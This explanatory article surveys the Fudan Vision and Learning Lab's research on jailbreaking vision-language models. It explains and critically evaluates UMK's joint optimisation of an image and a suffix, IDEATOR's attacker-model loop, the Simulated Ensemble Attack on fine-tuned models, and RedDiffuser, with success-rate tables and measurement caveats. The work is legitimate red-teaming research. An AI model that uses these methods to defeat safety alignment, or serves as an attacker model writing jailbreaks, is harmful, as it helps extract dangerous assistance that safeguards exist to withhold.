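# Fudan Vision and Learning Lab's research on jailbreaking large vision-language models

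## The laboratory, vision-language models and how jailbreaks are measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. An encoder turns each image into vectors, which the language model processes together with the text of the prompt. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, a process called safety alignment. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. Since 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai including Ruofan Wang, Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang has published several methods for jailbreaking VLMs and has turned the output of one of them into a public safety benchmark.

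The series began with *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the ACM Multimedia conference. It introduced the Universal Master Key, an image and a string of text computed together so that the same pair works with many different harmful requests. *IDEATOR* (2024), which the group presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025, uses one VLM to write jailbreaks for another and supplied the material for the benchmark VLJailbreakBench. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* followed in August 2025 and covers attacks on models fine-tuned from a public one.

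### The laboratory and its partners

The Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory, founded by Jiang, includes both main papers in its publication list. The papers themselves list their Fudan authors only under the university, its schools and, in 2024, the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Intelligent Information Processing. The Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory describes its work as ranging from large-scale video recognition and captioning to trustworthy machine learning. According to Fudan University's *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang* page, Jiang has been a professor there since 2011 and vice president of the university since December 2023. Ruofan Wang is first author of both papers, and Ma, an associate professor whose main field is trustworthy AI, is a corresponding author on both.

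The laboratory's outside partners varied from paper to paper. The Universal Master Key had co-authors at the Shanghai company DataGrand and at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The conference version of IDEATOR (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has five authors at Fudan, two at Huawei (Bo Wang and Xiaosen Wang) and two at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Yan Teng and Yingchun Wang). Jailbreaking is a small part of the Fudan laboratory's work. By its own count, it had fifteen papers at that conference, most of them on other subjects. It also works on defences, including BlueSuffix, a 2025 method for protecting VLMs against jailbreaks.

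### How a vision-language model goes together

Wang and colleagues describe three parts of MiniGPT-4, the open model at the centre of both main papers' experiments. The first is a pretrained image encoder, a vision transformer followed by a module called a Q-Former, which condenses the picture. The second is a single linear layer that maps the encoder's output into the space in which the language model represents words. The third is the language model, Vicuna, a chatbot derived from Meta's LLaMA. An image takes up 32 tokens of Vicuna's input, where a token is a word or a piece of one. MiniGPT-4's developers kept Vicuna's weights frozen and trained the model on a large collection of image-text pairs, then on a smaller, cleaner one.

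Freezing the language model matters for safety because Vicuna's tendency to refuse comes entirely from training done before the encoder was attached. Other VLMs do adjust the language model. LLaVA's developers, for example, joined an encoder called CLIP to a LLaMA model and fine-tuned the combined model on instructions about pictures. But such data doesn't necessarily include examples of refusing instructions.

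An image also gives an attacker more freedom than text does. Text is discrete, so changing a prompt means swapping whole tokens. An image has many pixels with nearly continuous values, so an attacker who can compute gradients (how much each small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output) can adjust all of them a little at a time. Image encoders also have weaknesses of their own. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that encoders often come from earlier training on images alone and inherit the sensitivity to tiny pixel changes that researchers found long ago in image classifiers.

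*MMAligner* (2026) tested how well a model's text alignment holds up when images are added. It gave the same models unsafe requests as text alone and as an equivalent combination of text and image. The average refusal rate of four open models fell by 31.61% with the combined versions, and LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of them. The drop was 26.02% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22.12% for Gemini-3-Flash, so the problem persists in models newer than those the Fudan group first studied. To test whether the models had misread the images, the paper checked whether the answers that were not refusals addressed the intent of the request. It attributes the drop to a failure of the safety mechanism rather than of perception.

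The usual explanation is that the connecting layer converts images into the language model's vectors only roughly. *Text2VLM* (2025), which moved parts of text prompts into images and also saw refusals fall, names the joining of separately trained components as a likely cause. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) examined one model, Qwen2-VL. It located the region where the language model represents keywords from six categories of risk, then measured how close the image's vectors came to that region at each layer. In successful jailbreaks the vectors were too far away, even though the picture contained the harmful content. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) compared several open models and found that those with a larger distance between image and text vectors behaved less safely. The distance arises in pretraining and persists through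 fine-tuning. The correlation may have other causes, since the models also differ in many other ways.

Text alignment does carry over to visual input to some extent, though. Researchers can find directions in a language model's internal activations that are associated with refusing, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) showed that directions derived from text still work on images and video. Strengthening them made the models safer, but the effect varied by model and layer, and without a correction it also made models refuse harmless images. So the models have a refusal mechanism, but images often fail to trigger it. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) concludes, with about the right caution, that text-based safety training "does not automatically generalize" to harmful intent shown visually.

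### The attacks on which the group built

Two attacks from 2023 supplied the parts of the Universal Master Key. Andy Zou and colleagues devised Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) for models that read only text. It looks for an adversarial suffix, a string that usually means nothing to a person and that changes the model's behaviour when it follows a request. The search does not aim at harmful content directly. It aims at an answer that begins by agreeing and restating the request, on the theory that a model which has begun to comply will tend to go on. Write gᵢ for a harmful request, tᵢ for the agreeing opening that belongs to it, and s for the suffix. GCG then looks for the s that minimises

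−Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | gᵢ followed by s),

which is the same as making the agreeing openings as probable as possible over all the sample requests at once. Because tokens are discrete, the search cannot slide smoothly towards a solution. At each step it uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for single tokens, tries them out, and keeps the one that lowers the sum most.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues attacked through the picture. Their method had no name until Wang and colleagues called it the Visual Adversarial Jailbreak Method (VAJM). It computes one adversarial image x that makes a collection of 66 hateful sentences h₁, h₂ and so on as likely as possible when the model receives no text at all:

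minimise −Σᵢ log p(hᵢ | x, no text).

Here the search can use projected gradient descent, which shifts each pixel's value slightly in the helpful direction while keeping it within the permitted range. Surprisingly, the image also makes the model less restrictive about requests that have little to do with those sentences.

GCG and VAJM are universal attacks, meaning that each reuses one fixed suffix or image across many requests. A model attacked with GCG may agree to a request and then write something harmless. VAJM can produce text that is toxic but unrelated to the request, because its objective doesn't reward following instructions. The Universal Master Key was an attempt to avoid both failures.

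Both also need white-box access, because the attacker must have the target's weights to compute gradients. With a commercial model, an attacker normally has only black-box access and can only send queries and read answers. One way to attack such a model is transfer, which means computing an attack on an open model and trying it on a closed one. The other is to avoid gradients, as typographic attacks do. FigStep, by Yichen Gong and colleagues, turns the harmful text into an image, so that the request enters through the encoder. MM-SafetyBench, by Xin Liu and colleagues, pairs a reworded request with a relevant image, and researchers use it both as an attack and as a test set. Such images have a meaning that a person can read, but they come from a fixed, hand-designed procedure, and *IDEATOR* criticises their lack of variety.

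*Simulated Ensemble Attack* places the grey-box case between white-box and black-box access. In this case, a company fine-tunes a public VLM on its own data and keeps the resulting weights private, so the attacker has only the public original. Of the 65 peer-reviewed studies that Jain and colleagues characterised in detail, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box, 4 assume grey-box, and 9 cover several levels.

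### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the group's results are attack success rates (ASRs) on AdvBench, a list that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The group uses the part with 520 harmful instructions, mostly requests for dangerous or illegal advice. Each instruction is paired with the opening of a compliant reply, which GCG needs as a target. Both main papers test on 100 of these instructions. AdvBench contains duplicates and near-duplicates, so researchers who want distinct requests often use a subset of 50 without them. The repetition matters for universal attacks because a random split of the full list can leave near-copies of the requests used to compute the attack among those used to test it.

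An ASR is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a response counted as harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula which, for n requests and at most K attempts at each, comes to

ASR = (number of requests with at least one response that the judge accepts) / n.

The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. The result is a share of requests, not of responses, and the experimenter chooses the judge, K and the requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens the resulting confusion to a medical trial that compares one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, a comparison that is worthless even if both rates are accurate.

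The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three text-only models and scored them in three ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when another language model assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of these responses from one model and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. No automatic judge is always the strictest. A trained classifier found no successes for a fiction-based attack called DeepInception, while the language-model judge gave it a 37.3% success rate.

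For this reason, the Fudan group judged its main experiments by hand and counted an output as a success only if it was harmful, relevant and useful. This is a better standard than matching phrases, but borderline cases still depend on the judges' opinions, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many people judged the Universal Master Key results or how often they agreed. VLJailbreakBench, which has thousands of samples, uses a model as the judge.

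The number of attempts matters nearly as much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 attempts, even though the attack itself is no better. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a guide, but the effect is large in practice. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 without any attack, and none succeeded in their main benchmark. When they asked for 100 responses to each request, the language-model judge marked at least one response as a success for half of the requests. *IDEATOR*'s success rate on MiniGPT-4 is 45% with a single attempt and 94% with up to 21, so the 94% is not directly comparable with the rate for a universal image that gets one try per request.

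ASR also depends on how often a model complies without an attack. Suppose model A answers 40 of 100 harmful requests without an attack and 70 with one, while model B answers 5 of 100 without an attack and 60 with one. The attack on A has the higher ASR. But if both models still answer every request under attack that they would have answered anyway, the attack on A overcame 30 of 60 refusals (50%), and the attack on B overcame 55 of 95 (about 58%).

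Without an attack, MiniGPT-4 complied with 37% of the AdvBench requests in the Universal Master Key paper and 35% in *IDEATOR*, where the rates for LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Chameleon were 7%, 12% and 16%. GCG's 50% on MiniGPT-4 is a gain of 13 points over the 37%. On a second test set, 40 instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote, the rate for violence and crime was 57.3% with and without GCG, and the rate for disinformation was slightly lower with GCG (48.9%) than without an attack (53.3%). Wang and colleagues drew five answers per instruction, and the disinformation percentages fit a category of nine instructions, so the difference would be two answers out of 45. Even with 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points from chance alone. VAJM scored 64% on MiniGPT-4 in one of the group's papers and 68% in the other.

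## Optimising an image and a text suffix together

The Universal Master Key (UMK) consists of an image and a text suffix. An attacker shows the model the image and adds the suffix to whatever harmful request they want answered. Wang and colleagues compute the pair in two stages.

### The two stages

The first stage involves only the image. It starts from random noise and takes over VAJM's objective unchanged, minimising −Σᵢ log p(hᵢ | x, no text) over the image x for the same 66 hateful sentences. The second stage brings in the suffix s and changes the goal. For 66 harmful requests gᵢ from AdvBench, each with its agreeing opening tᵢ, the search is now to

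minimise over x and s: −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, gᵢ followed by s).

This is GCG's objective with an image added. Since the image and the suffix both reach the language model as vectors, one backward pass gives gradients for both. Projected gradient descent then adjusts the pixels, and GCG's search replaces tokens in the suffix.

Wang and colleagues give an example of how each objective fails on its own. When they asked for a computer virus, the model under VAJM produced a tirade about careless humans who spread viruses. The second stage addresses this by rewarding the model for taking up the request. GCG-V, their image-only version of GCG, failed in the opposite way. When they asked for a message encouraging suicide, the model agreed but then urged the reader to seek help. The first stage is meant to prevent this by making the model more inclined towards harmful text before it learns to agree.

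### Results on MiniGPT-4

Wang and colleagues ran the main test on 100 AdvBench requests not used in the optimisation and judged MiniGPT-4's answers by hand. The group later repeated the comparison for *IDEATOR*, again with 100 AdvBench requests.

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | ASR, 2024 test | ASR, later re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 37% | 35% |
| GCG | suffix | 50% | 50% |
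| VAJM | image | 64% | 68% |
| GCG-V | image | 83% | 85% |
| UMK | image and suffix | 96% | 94% |

GCG-V has the same objective as GCG but optimises the image instead of the suffix. This change added 33 points in the first test, the largest gain between related attacks. UMK scored 13 points higher than GCG-V.

Two ablations help explain those 13 points. With both objectives but no suffix, the ASR was 89%, so the hateful first stage adds 6 points to GCG-V. With image and suffix but only the agreeing objective, it was 92%, so the suffix adds 9. The full method's 96% is only four requests better than that, though. Even if the two versions differed on those four requests and no others, a split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. There is good evidence that UMK beats GCG-V, but little that the full method needs its first stage.

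The 96% success rate looks stable. With 100 test requests, sampling error gives a range of about 90% to 98%, which includes the 94% from the re-run. But the same group ran both tests on the same model, and some test requests may be near-copies of the 66 used for optimisation.

If MiniGPT-4 still answered the 37 requests that it answers without an attack, UMK overcame 59 of its 63 refusals. That's a high share, but the refusals come from Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, without human feedback on harmful requests. Results on one weakly aligned model are little evidence of how well UMK would work on models with more safety training.

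*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), co-authored by Xingjun Ma of the Fudan group, fills part of this gap by testing UMK on Qwen2-VL-7B. Without an attack, the model complied with only 0.38% of AdvBench requests. UMK raised that to 70.00%, as judged by a trained classifier, although Cui, Li and colleagues had optimised it on requests from another dataset. The gain is larger than the 59 points on MiniGPT-4. VAJM stayed at 0.38%, even though they had computed its image for this same model. That fits the original diagnosis that an image optimised only for hateful text doesn't make a model follow harmful requests.

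### Where UMK lost, and what the suffix adds

The 40 instructions in the second test came from *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023). UMK beat VAJM on identity attacks (87.7% against 81.5%), disinformation (95.6% against 82.2%) and violence and crime (98.7% against 85.3%). It did worse than VAJM on X-risk, which covers hostility to the human race (46.7% against 60%).

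Qi and colleagues don't state in the paper how many instructions each category has, but Wang and colleagues' percentages fit 13 on identity attacks, 9 on disinformation and 15 on violence and crime, which leaves only 3 of the 40 for X-risk. Qi and colleagues' own X-risk results, based on ten answers per instruction, are all multiples of one thirtieth, which is also consistent with three instructions. At five answers per instruction, UMK therefore succeeded with 7 of 15 answers and VAJM with 9. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the form of the instructions, because most in this category are questions, while UMK was optimised on commands. They may be right, since GCG-V, also optimised on commands, succeeded with only 1 of 15 answers, compared with 5 without an attack, but three instructions are too few to be sure.

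The other 37 instructions are more informative. Among them, VAJM beat GCG-V on identity attacks and disinformation, though it had done much worse on AdvBench. Each of these attacks does best on requests that resemble the material it was optimised on. UMK uses both kinds of material and came first on both test sets, which supports the two-stage design better than the four-point ablation does.

Wang and colleagues replaced the suffix with a second adversarial image to test whether the suffix matters because it is text. Two images worked worse in every category, even though an image takes up more tokens than the suffix (32 against 20). Success fell to 68.9% on disinformation and 6.7% on X-risk. The model often agreed twice, or agreed and then stopped. Wang and colleagues suggest that two images with the same objective outweigh the request. They also note that VLMs train mostly on single images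 with text, so a pair of images is an unfamiliar input. If that is the cause, the test shows that MiniGPT-4 handles two images poorly, not that text has a general advantage.

A third test used the UMK image without its suffix and measured how often MiniGPT-4 continued 1,225 provocative sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark in a toxic way. One automatic classifier, Perspective API, rated 34.31% of the continuations as toxic without an attack, 67.17% with VAJM, 71.98% with GCG-V and 76.98% with UMK. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the toxic meaning from the first stage survives the second. The breakdown by type of toxicity suggests that what survives is more a general tendency toward coarse language than the content of the first stage. Identity attacks, the main theme of the 66 sentences, appeared in 18.05% of continuations with VAJM but in only 7.34% with UMK,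 close to GCG-V's 6.42%. Most of the increase was in profanity.

### Why the attack stays with one model

Wang and colleagues concede that UMK transfers poorly between models. They attribute this to differences in architecture, parameters and tokenizers (which split text into tokens). Because the image and suffix are close to gibberish, their effect depends on how a particular model processes them.

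Qi and colleagues had been more hopeful about VAJM's transfer to other models. Their MiniGPT-4 images raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on a version of LLaVA with stronger alignment. But these figures come from the strongest of four images for each pair of models, and another of the four left LLaVA at 6.5%, below its 9.2% rate without an attack. InstructBLIP is also closely related to MiniGPT-4, since both use a frozen Vicuna. And a rise in toxic language is weaker evidence of a jailbreak than an answer to a harmful request.

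In a much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether full jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised images to make harmful yet helpful answers likely, first against one model at a time and then against groups of eight, and had Claude 3 Opus score the answers. Every image jailbroke the models it was optimised against, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. Hardly any worked on another model, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. Optimising an image against eight models at once didn't help it transfer to a model outside the group.

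Attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one, which may explain the failure. A suffix of 20 tokens allows at most about 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, while the number of possible images in the study has roughly two million digits. With so many possible images, the search can find one that works on all eight models by exploiting quirks of those eight. Schaeffer and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture and stress that they are not claiming transferable attacks don't exist. Their study covers only images, so it doesn't test UMK's combination of image and suffix, but it makes the poor transfer of UMK's image unsurprising.

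To find the conditions under which transfer begins, they then took models that had started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. An image that scored about 87.5% on the model they had attacked scored 40% to 60% on the others, up from about 15% without optimisation. Transfer also faded as a single model went on training. An image optimised on the model after one pass through the data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, where the baseline was about 30%. Images did not transfer at all to a model whose developers had first trained the connecting layer separately.

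That last result suggests that how image information enters the language model matters a great deal. Attacking models closely related to the target could still help. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against eight such models together, it worked almost as well on a ninth as on those eight. The one exception was again the model with the separately trained connecting layer.

### Reaching fine-tuned models through their base

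Closely related models are common in practice because companies fine-tune public VLMs. But in this grey-box case, the attacker has only the public original and usually no set of eight similar models. The Simulated Ensemble Attack (SEA) simulates such a set instead. It assumes that fine-tuning changes the image encoder's weights only slightly. At each optimisation step, SEA therefore adds fresh random noise δ to the encoder's weights θ and improves the image for that altered model. The image then has to work for a range of weights close to the originals, where the fine-tuned versions presumably lie.

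SEA keeps UMK's two stages but drops the optimised suffix. In its place it adds a plain instruction to each request, telling the model to begin with the agreeing opening. With that instruction, the second stage becomes

minimise over x: −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, gᵢ with the instruction; θ + δ),

with a new δ every time. The noise makes the gradients erratic, and the instruction compensates by making the target less improbable from the start.

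The attacks targeted Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Some versions were fine-tuned on a general dataset of 205,000 examples, and others on 3,927 safety examples with written reasoning. The safety data helped against prompts that simply told the model to begin its answer by agreeing. On the smaller model, this instruction alone had an attack success rate of 90.38% before safety tuning and 5.77% after it.

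The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 7-billion-parameter model after safety tuning different parts of it. The ordinary images are the best of four, each with a different limit on how much the pixel values may change.

| Parts that the safety tuning changed | Instruction alone | Ordinary adversarial image | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.31% | 70.83% | 93.08% |
| Language model and connecting layer | 1.54% | 65.26% | 92.63% |
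| Language model and image encoder | 1.92% | 0.00% | 89.23% |
| Everything | 1.92% | 0.00% | 86.54% |

Ordinary images lost their effect exactly when tuning changed the image encoder, the part that SEA perturbs. The ablation on the fully tuned model is consistent with this. SEA scored 1.92% without the noise and 17.69% without the instruction. The 1.92% score matters most for a fair comparison because it comes from pairing an ordinary image with SEA's instruction. The instruction alone scored the same, so the ordinary image added nothing.

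There is a problem with what these percentages count. An answer is a success if it contains the agreeing opening and none of a list of refusal phrases. But SEA's own instruction asks for that opening. The UMK paper had avoided keyword scoring of this sort because it inflates success rates, and one of its own examples shows how: the model that agreed to encourage suicide and then urged the reader to seek help would probably count as a success here. The 86.54% tells us how often the model agreed, and we don't know how often it went on to give harmful help. (The test also covers all 520 AdvBench requests, including the 50 used to compute the image, though that is too small an overlap to explain the gap to 0%.)

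A toxicity test without the instruction partly answers the objection. The researchers gave the fully safety-tuned model the SEA image and the openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API found at least one toxic attribute in 58.18% of the continuations, against 15.11% without an attack. Ordinary images lowered the rate to between 8% and 11%. So the SEA image alone changes what a fine-tuned model writes, beyond an opening phrase. But most of the toxic continuations contained profanity, which is very different from usable instructions for a crime. Judging the answers to the AdvBench requests by hand would have settled the question.

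General fine-tuning creates a second weakness that needs no adversarial image. When only the language model was tuned on the general dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 45.38% of harmful requests, up from 0.38%. A company that adapts a public VLM may therefore weaken its refusals while keeping the base model's sensitivity to particular images. Safety tuning restores the refusals but, judging by the SEA results, doesn't remove that sensitivity, so keeping the tuned weights private protects the model less than it seems to.

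It is less clear how far this holds for commercial products. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* covers one family of models fine-tuned on small datasets, while companies may use millions of examples. Schaeffer and colleagues saw transfer fade with continued training, which is a reason to expect lower success rates on models trained that heavily. SEA also transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family.

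### The 2026 re-test

Cui and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-7B as a surrogate, the model on which the attacker computes the image, and tried the results on five other open VLMs. They tested UMK and VAJM but not SEA. On the other models, UMK did worse on average than no attack. On SafeBench, a set of harmful requests, it succeeded 97.78% of the time on the surrogate and 20.00% on average on the other models, which complied with 40.57% of the requests without any attack. On AdvBench, the other models averaged 5.19% with UMK and 5.96% without an attack. The meaningless suffix may distract other models from the request or make them more likely to refuse. Among three small commercial models, only GPT-4.1-nano had a higher rate with UMK, rising from 26.00% to 37.78%.

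Their own attack, UltraBreak, is based on the idea that the search has too much freedom. It randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image during optimisation and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so that only robust patterns survive. Some of these look like letters. UltraBreak also rewards outputs whose vectors are close in meaning to the target, rather than requiring an exact agreeing phrase. Cui and colleagues blame much of the earlier failure to transfer on the exact phrase, which, combined with limits on the image, makes the objective so uneven that the search gets stuck in poor solutions.

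With the same surrogate, UltraBreak averaged 71.05% on SafeBench and 52.19% on AdvBench across the five other models. On Qwen2.5-VL, which had resisted SEA, it reached 35.77% on AdvBench from a baseline of zero. Images can therefore transfer from a single open model, so the results of Schaeffer and colleagues apply to the attacks they tried and don't show that VLMs are generally immune. *IDEATOR* had already achieved high transfer rates using images and text that a person can understand.

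Some of UltraBreak's success comes from its text instruction, a version of SEA's, rather than its image. On AdvBench, the instruction alone raised the attack success rate on LLaVA from 21.35% to 91.15%, and adding the image raised it only to 92.88%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction alone had almost no effect (0.38%), so the image was essential.

UltraBreak had little success against larger commercial models. On a selection of requests from SafeBench and AdvBench, GPT-5 complied with 26% under UltraBreak and 24% without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 20% and 30%. Under UMK, GPT-5 stayed at 24% and Claude fell to 16%. Cui and colleagues attribute UltraBreak's weak transfer to the small size of their surrogate model. Among open Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and a smaller target. They lacked the computing power to test a surrogate as large as the commercial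 models, so they could not separate the effect of model size from the effect of better safety training.

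## IDEATOR: one vision-language model writing jailbreaks for another

Unlike UMK and SEA, which need the weights of some model to compute their images, IDEATOR, which the group first posted in October 2024, needs only the victim model's answers. One VLM, the attacker model, writes a jailbreak much as a person would, reads the victim model's reply and tries again. Patrick Chao and colleagues used one language model to attack another in this way in 2023, and IDEATOR adds images to the method.

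### The loop

The attacker starts with a harmful goal g. It writes a text prompt u₁ and a description d₁ of an image to go with it. Because the attacker can only output text, a diffusion model (an image generator that works by gradually removing noise) draws the image I₁ from the description. The victim receives the image and the text together and gives an answer r₁. In later rounds the attacker also sees the last image and the last answer, so round n is

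uₙ, dₙ = attacker(g, Iₙ₋₁, rₙ₋₁); Iₙ = diffusion(dₙ); rₙ = victim(Iₙ, uₙ).

Before each revision, the attacker writes a short analysis of the victim's last answer, which helps it adjust to how the previous attempt failed. The victim has no memory of earlier rounds, so repeated rephrasing of the same request can't make it more likely to refuse.

Depth is the number of rounds in one such sequence, counting the first. Breadth is the number of sequences that start from scratch, each of which may take a different approach, such as role-play or an emotional appeal. The main experiments use a breadth of 7 and a depth of 3, which allows 21 attempts per request. The loop stores every image-text pair without testing whether it succeeded, and the researchers judged the victim's answers by hand.

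IDEATOR needs no training because written instructions and an example are enough to put the attacker in its role. Unlike UMK, it also needs no sample requests. The drawback is that it carries nothing over from one request to the next.

The attacker has to be capable enough to invent a scenario and interpret a refusal, and weakly aligned enough not to refuse the task itself. The group chose the version of MiniGPT-4 built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, which is more capable than the 7-billion version and refuses less often than LLaMA. Customised versions of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, tended to avoid writing attacks. The same version of MiniGPT-4 was also the primary target, so the main result shows how well a weakly aligned model can jailbreak itself.

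### What the extra attempts add

IDEATOR succeeded on 94 of 100 AdvBench requests. The successful attacks took 5.34 queries on average, according to *IDEATOR*. If the six failures each used all 21 attempts, the average over all 100 requests would be about 6.3 queries.

The table gives the ASR for smaller searches.

| Depth | Breadth 1 | Breadth 3 | Breadth 5 | Breadth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
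| 2 | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

A single IDEATOR attempt succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the plain request. With 100 requests, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of IDEATOR's advantage therefore comes from repeated attempts. A fairer baseline would be the plain request repeated up to 21 times, since Nguyen and colleagues found that repetition alone can produce many successes.

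If the attempts were independent and each had a 45% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed on 1 − 0.55⁷ = 98.5% of requests. The measured rate was 85%. All seven fresh attempts failed on fifteen requests, rather than the expected one or two. The gap arises because MiniGPT-4 complies readily with some requests and hardly ever with others.

This matters for a formula in the appendix of *IDEATOR*. To explain the high success rate, it treats the attacker as a combination of many types of attack and approximates the total as

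ASR = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − ASRᵢ),

where ASRᵢ is the success rate of type i. The formula assumes that the types succeed independently. They may be less alike than seven attempts by the same attacker, but a request that the victim refuses firmly in a role-play is probably also harder to get past it with an emotional appeal. The estimate is likely to be too high. The appendix also argues that IDEATOR should do at least as well as any method whose attacks it can imitate. That holds only if it has enough attempts to find them.

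With three attempts, revising one sequence worked about as well as starting afresh each time (68% versus 64%). Variety seems to matter more with more attempts, as seven fresh starts (85%) did better than nine attempts split into three sequences of three rounds (80%). These differences amount to only a few requests, though.

The group also tested text and images separately on MiniGPT-4. Text alone succeeded on 86% of requests, images alone on 85%, and both together on 94%. Text and images differed by only one request, though *IDEATOR* describes images as less effective. MiniGPT-4 was more likely to reject text alone on crime, while images alone worked less well for hate speech and self-harm, which may be why the combination did best. Still, since text alone reached 86%, most of IDEATOR's success on MiniGPT-4 doesn't depend on the image.

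### The comparison with the Universal Master Key

UMK scored 94% in the same test, and *IDEATOR* calls the two attacks on par. They eventually get a similar share of requests answered, but UMK's success rate per attempt is 94%, compared with 45% for IDEATOR.

UMK does most of its computation beforehand, during optimisation, while IDEATOR has to generate new text and a new image for every attempt. UMK can't be used against commercial models, so MM-SafetyBench, another black-box attack, is the more practical comparison there. MM-SafetyBench scored 66% with a single try, and IDEATOR took about three attempts per request to match it.

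On the 40 instructions from Qi and colleagues, IDEATOR scored higher than UMK on identity attacks (100% against 87.7%) and X-risk (66.7% against 46.7%). UMK scored higher on disinformation (95.6% against 88.9%) and on violence and crime (98.7% against 93.3%). The scoring probably differs here too. IDEATOR's percentages match 13 of 13, 8 of 9, 14 of 15 and 2 of 3 instructions, which suggests that an instruction counted as a success if any attempt worked, whereas UMK's rates count individual answers.

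### Transfer and a defence

IDEATOR's clearest advantage over UMK is that its attacks transfer better to other models. The group tested image-text pairs generated against MiniGPT-4 on three other models, and *IDEATOR* reports success rates of 82% on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon. None of the three complied with more than 16% of the plain requests. InstructBLIP shares its language model with MiniGPT-4, but this version of LLaVA uses LLaMA-2-Chat, which has much stronger safety training. A role-play scenario or a drawn word has the same meaning for any model that can read it, unlike UMK's image. The transfer rates may also benefit from repetition, because the loop stores up to 21 pairs per request.

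The group then tested AdaShield-S, a defence that adds a safety instruction to the prompt. It is meant for attacks with a recognisable structure, such as harmful text drawn in an image. The table gives the ASR before and after adding it.

| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 69% → 37% | 44% → 6% | 11% → 16% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 66% → 37% | 46% → 5% | 29% → 27% |
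| IDEATOR | 94% → 84% | 82% → 73% | 88% → 87% |

The defence did little against any attack on InstructBLIP, so we can learn little about IDEATOR from those results. On the other two models, the typographic attacks lost 29 to 41 points, while IDEATOR lost 9 or 10. Its variety is one likely reason, because a warning about one kind of image doesn't cover a role-play. Repetition may also help. If seven independent attempts each have a 45% chance of success, at least one succeeds 98.5% of the time, and cutting the chance per attempt to 25% only lowers that to 87%.

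### Training the image generator, and a defence from the same group

IDEATOR uses its diffusion model without modifying it. In *RedDiffuser*, Wang and Ma (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate images that make a VLM's output more toxic. They first called the method Red Team Diffuser and presented it at ACM Multimedia in November 2026 as a tool for safety auditing.

They gave LLaVA provocative sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts to continue, and varied only the accompanying image. In the first stage, Gemini proposes image descriptions, and the search goes on as long as the continuations become more toxic. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to adjust the diffusion model's weights, with the reward

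toxicity of the continuation + λ × match between the image and its description.

The second term keeps the generator from drifting away from what it was asked to draw, and λ sets how much that counts.

On the 132 openings used for training, the share of toxic continuations rose from 58.0% with text alone to 68.7% with the best of four versions of RedDiffuser. On 1,067 other openings, it rose from 70.5% to 79.5%. Most of that second gain was achieved without reinforcement learning. A single image from an ordinary diffusion model raised the rate to 76.6%, and the first-stage search raised it to 77.6%. On the training openings, three of the four versions did worse than the search alone, which reached 64.1%.

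Images optimised on LLaVA also raised the rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash from 76.2% to 81.3%, and on Llama 3.2 Vision from 15.0% to 41.9%. The comparison is with text alone, so ordinary images might have caused much of the large rise on Llama.

In another test, two filters blocked sexual or violent images before they reached LLaVA. Images from the ordinary generator passed 50.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% for those from a version of RedDiffuser trained with the filters. The overall toxicity rate, which measures toxic language rather than attack success, rose from 37.5% to 69.4%. Blocked images produce no output, so the rate among images that passed was about 75% for the ordinary generator and 73% for the trained one. Training helped images pass the filters but did not make them more effective once through.

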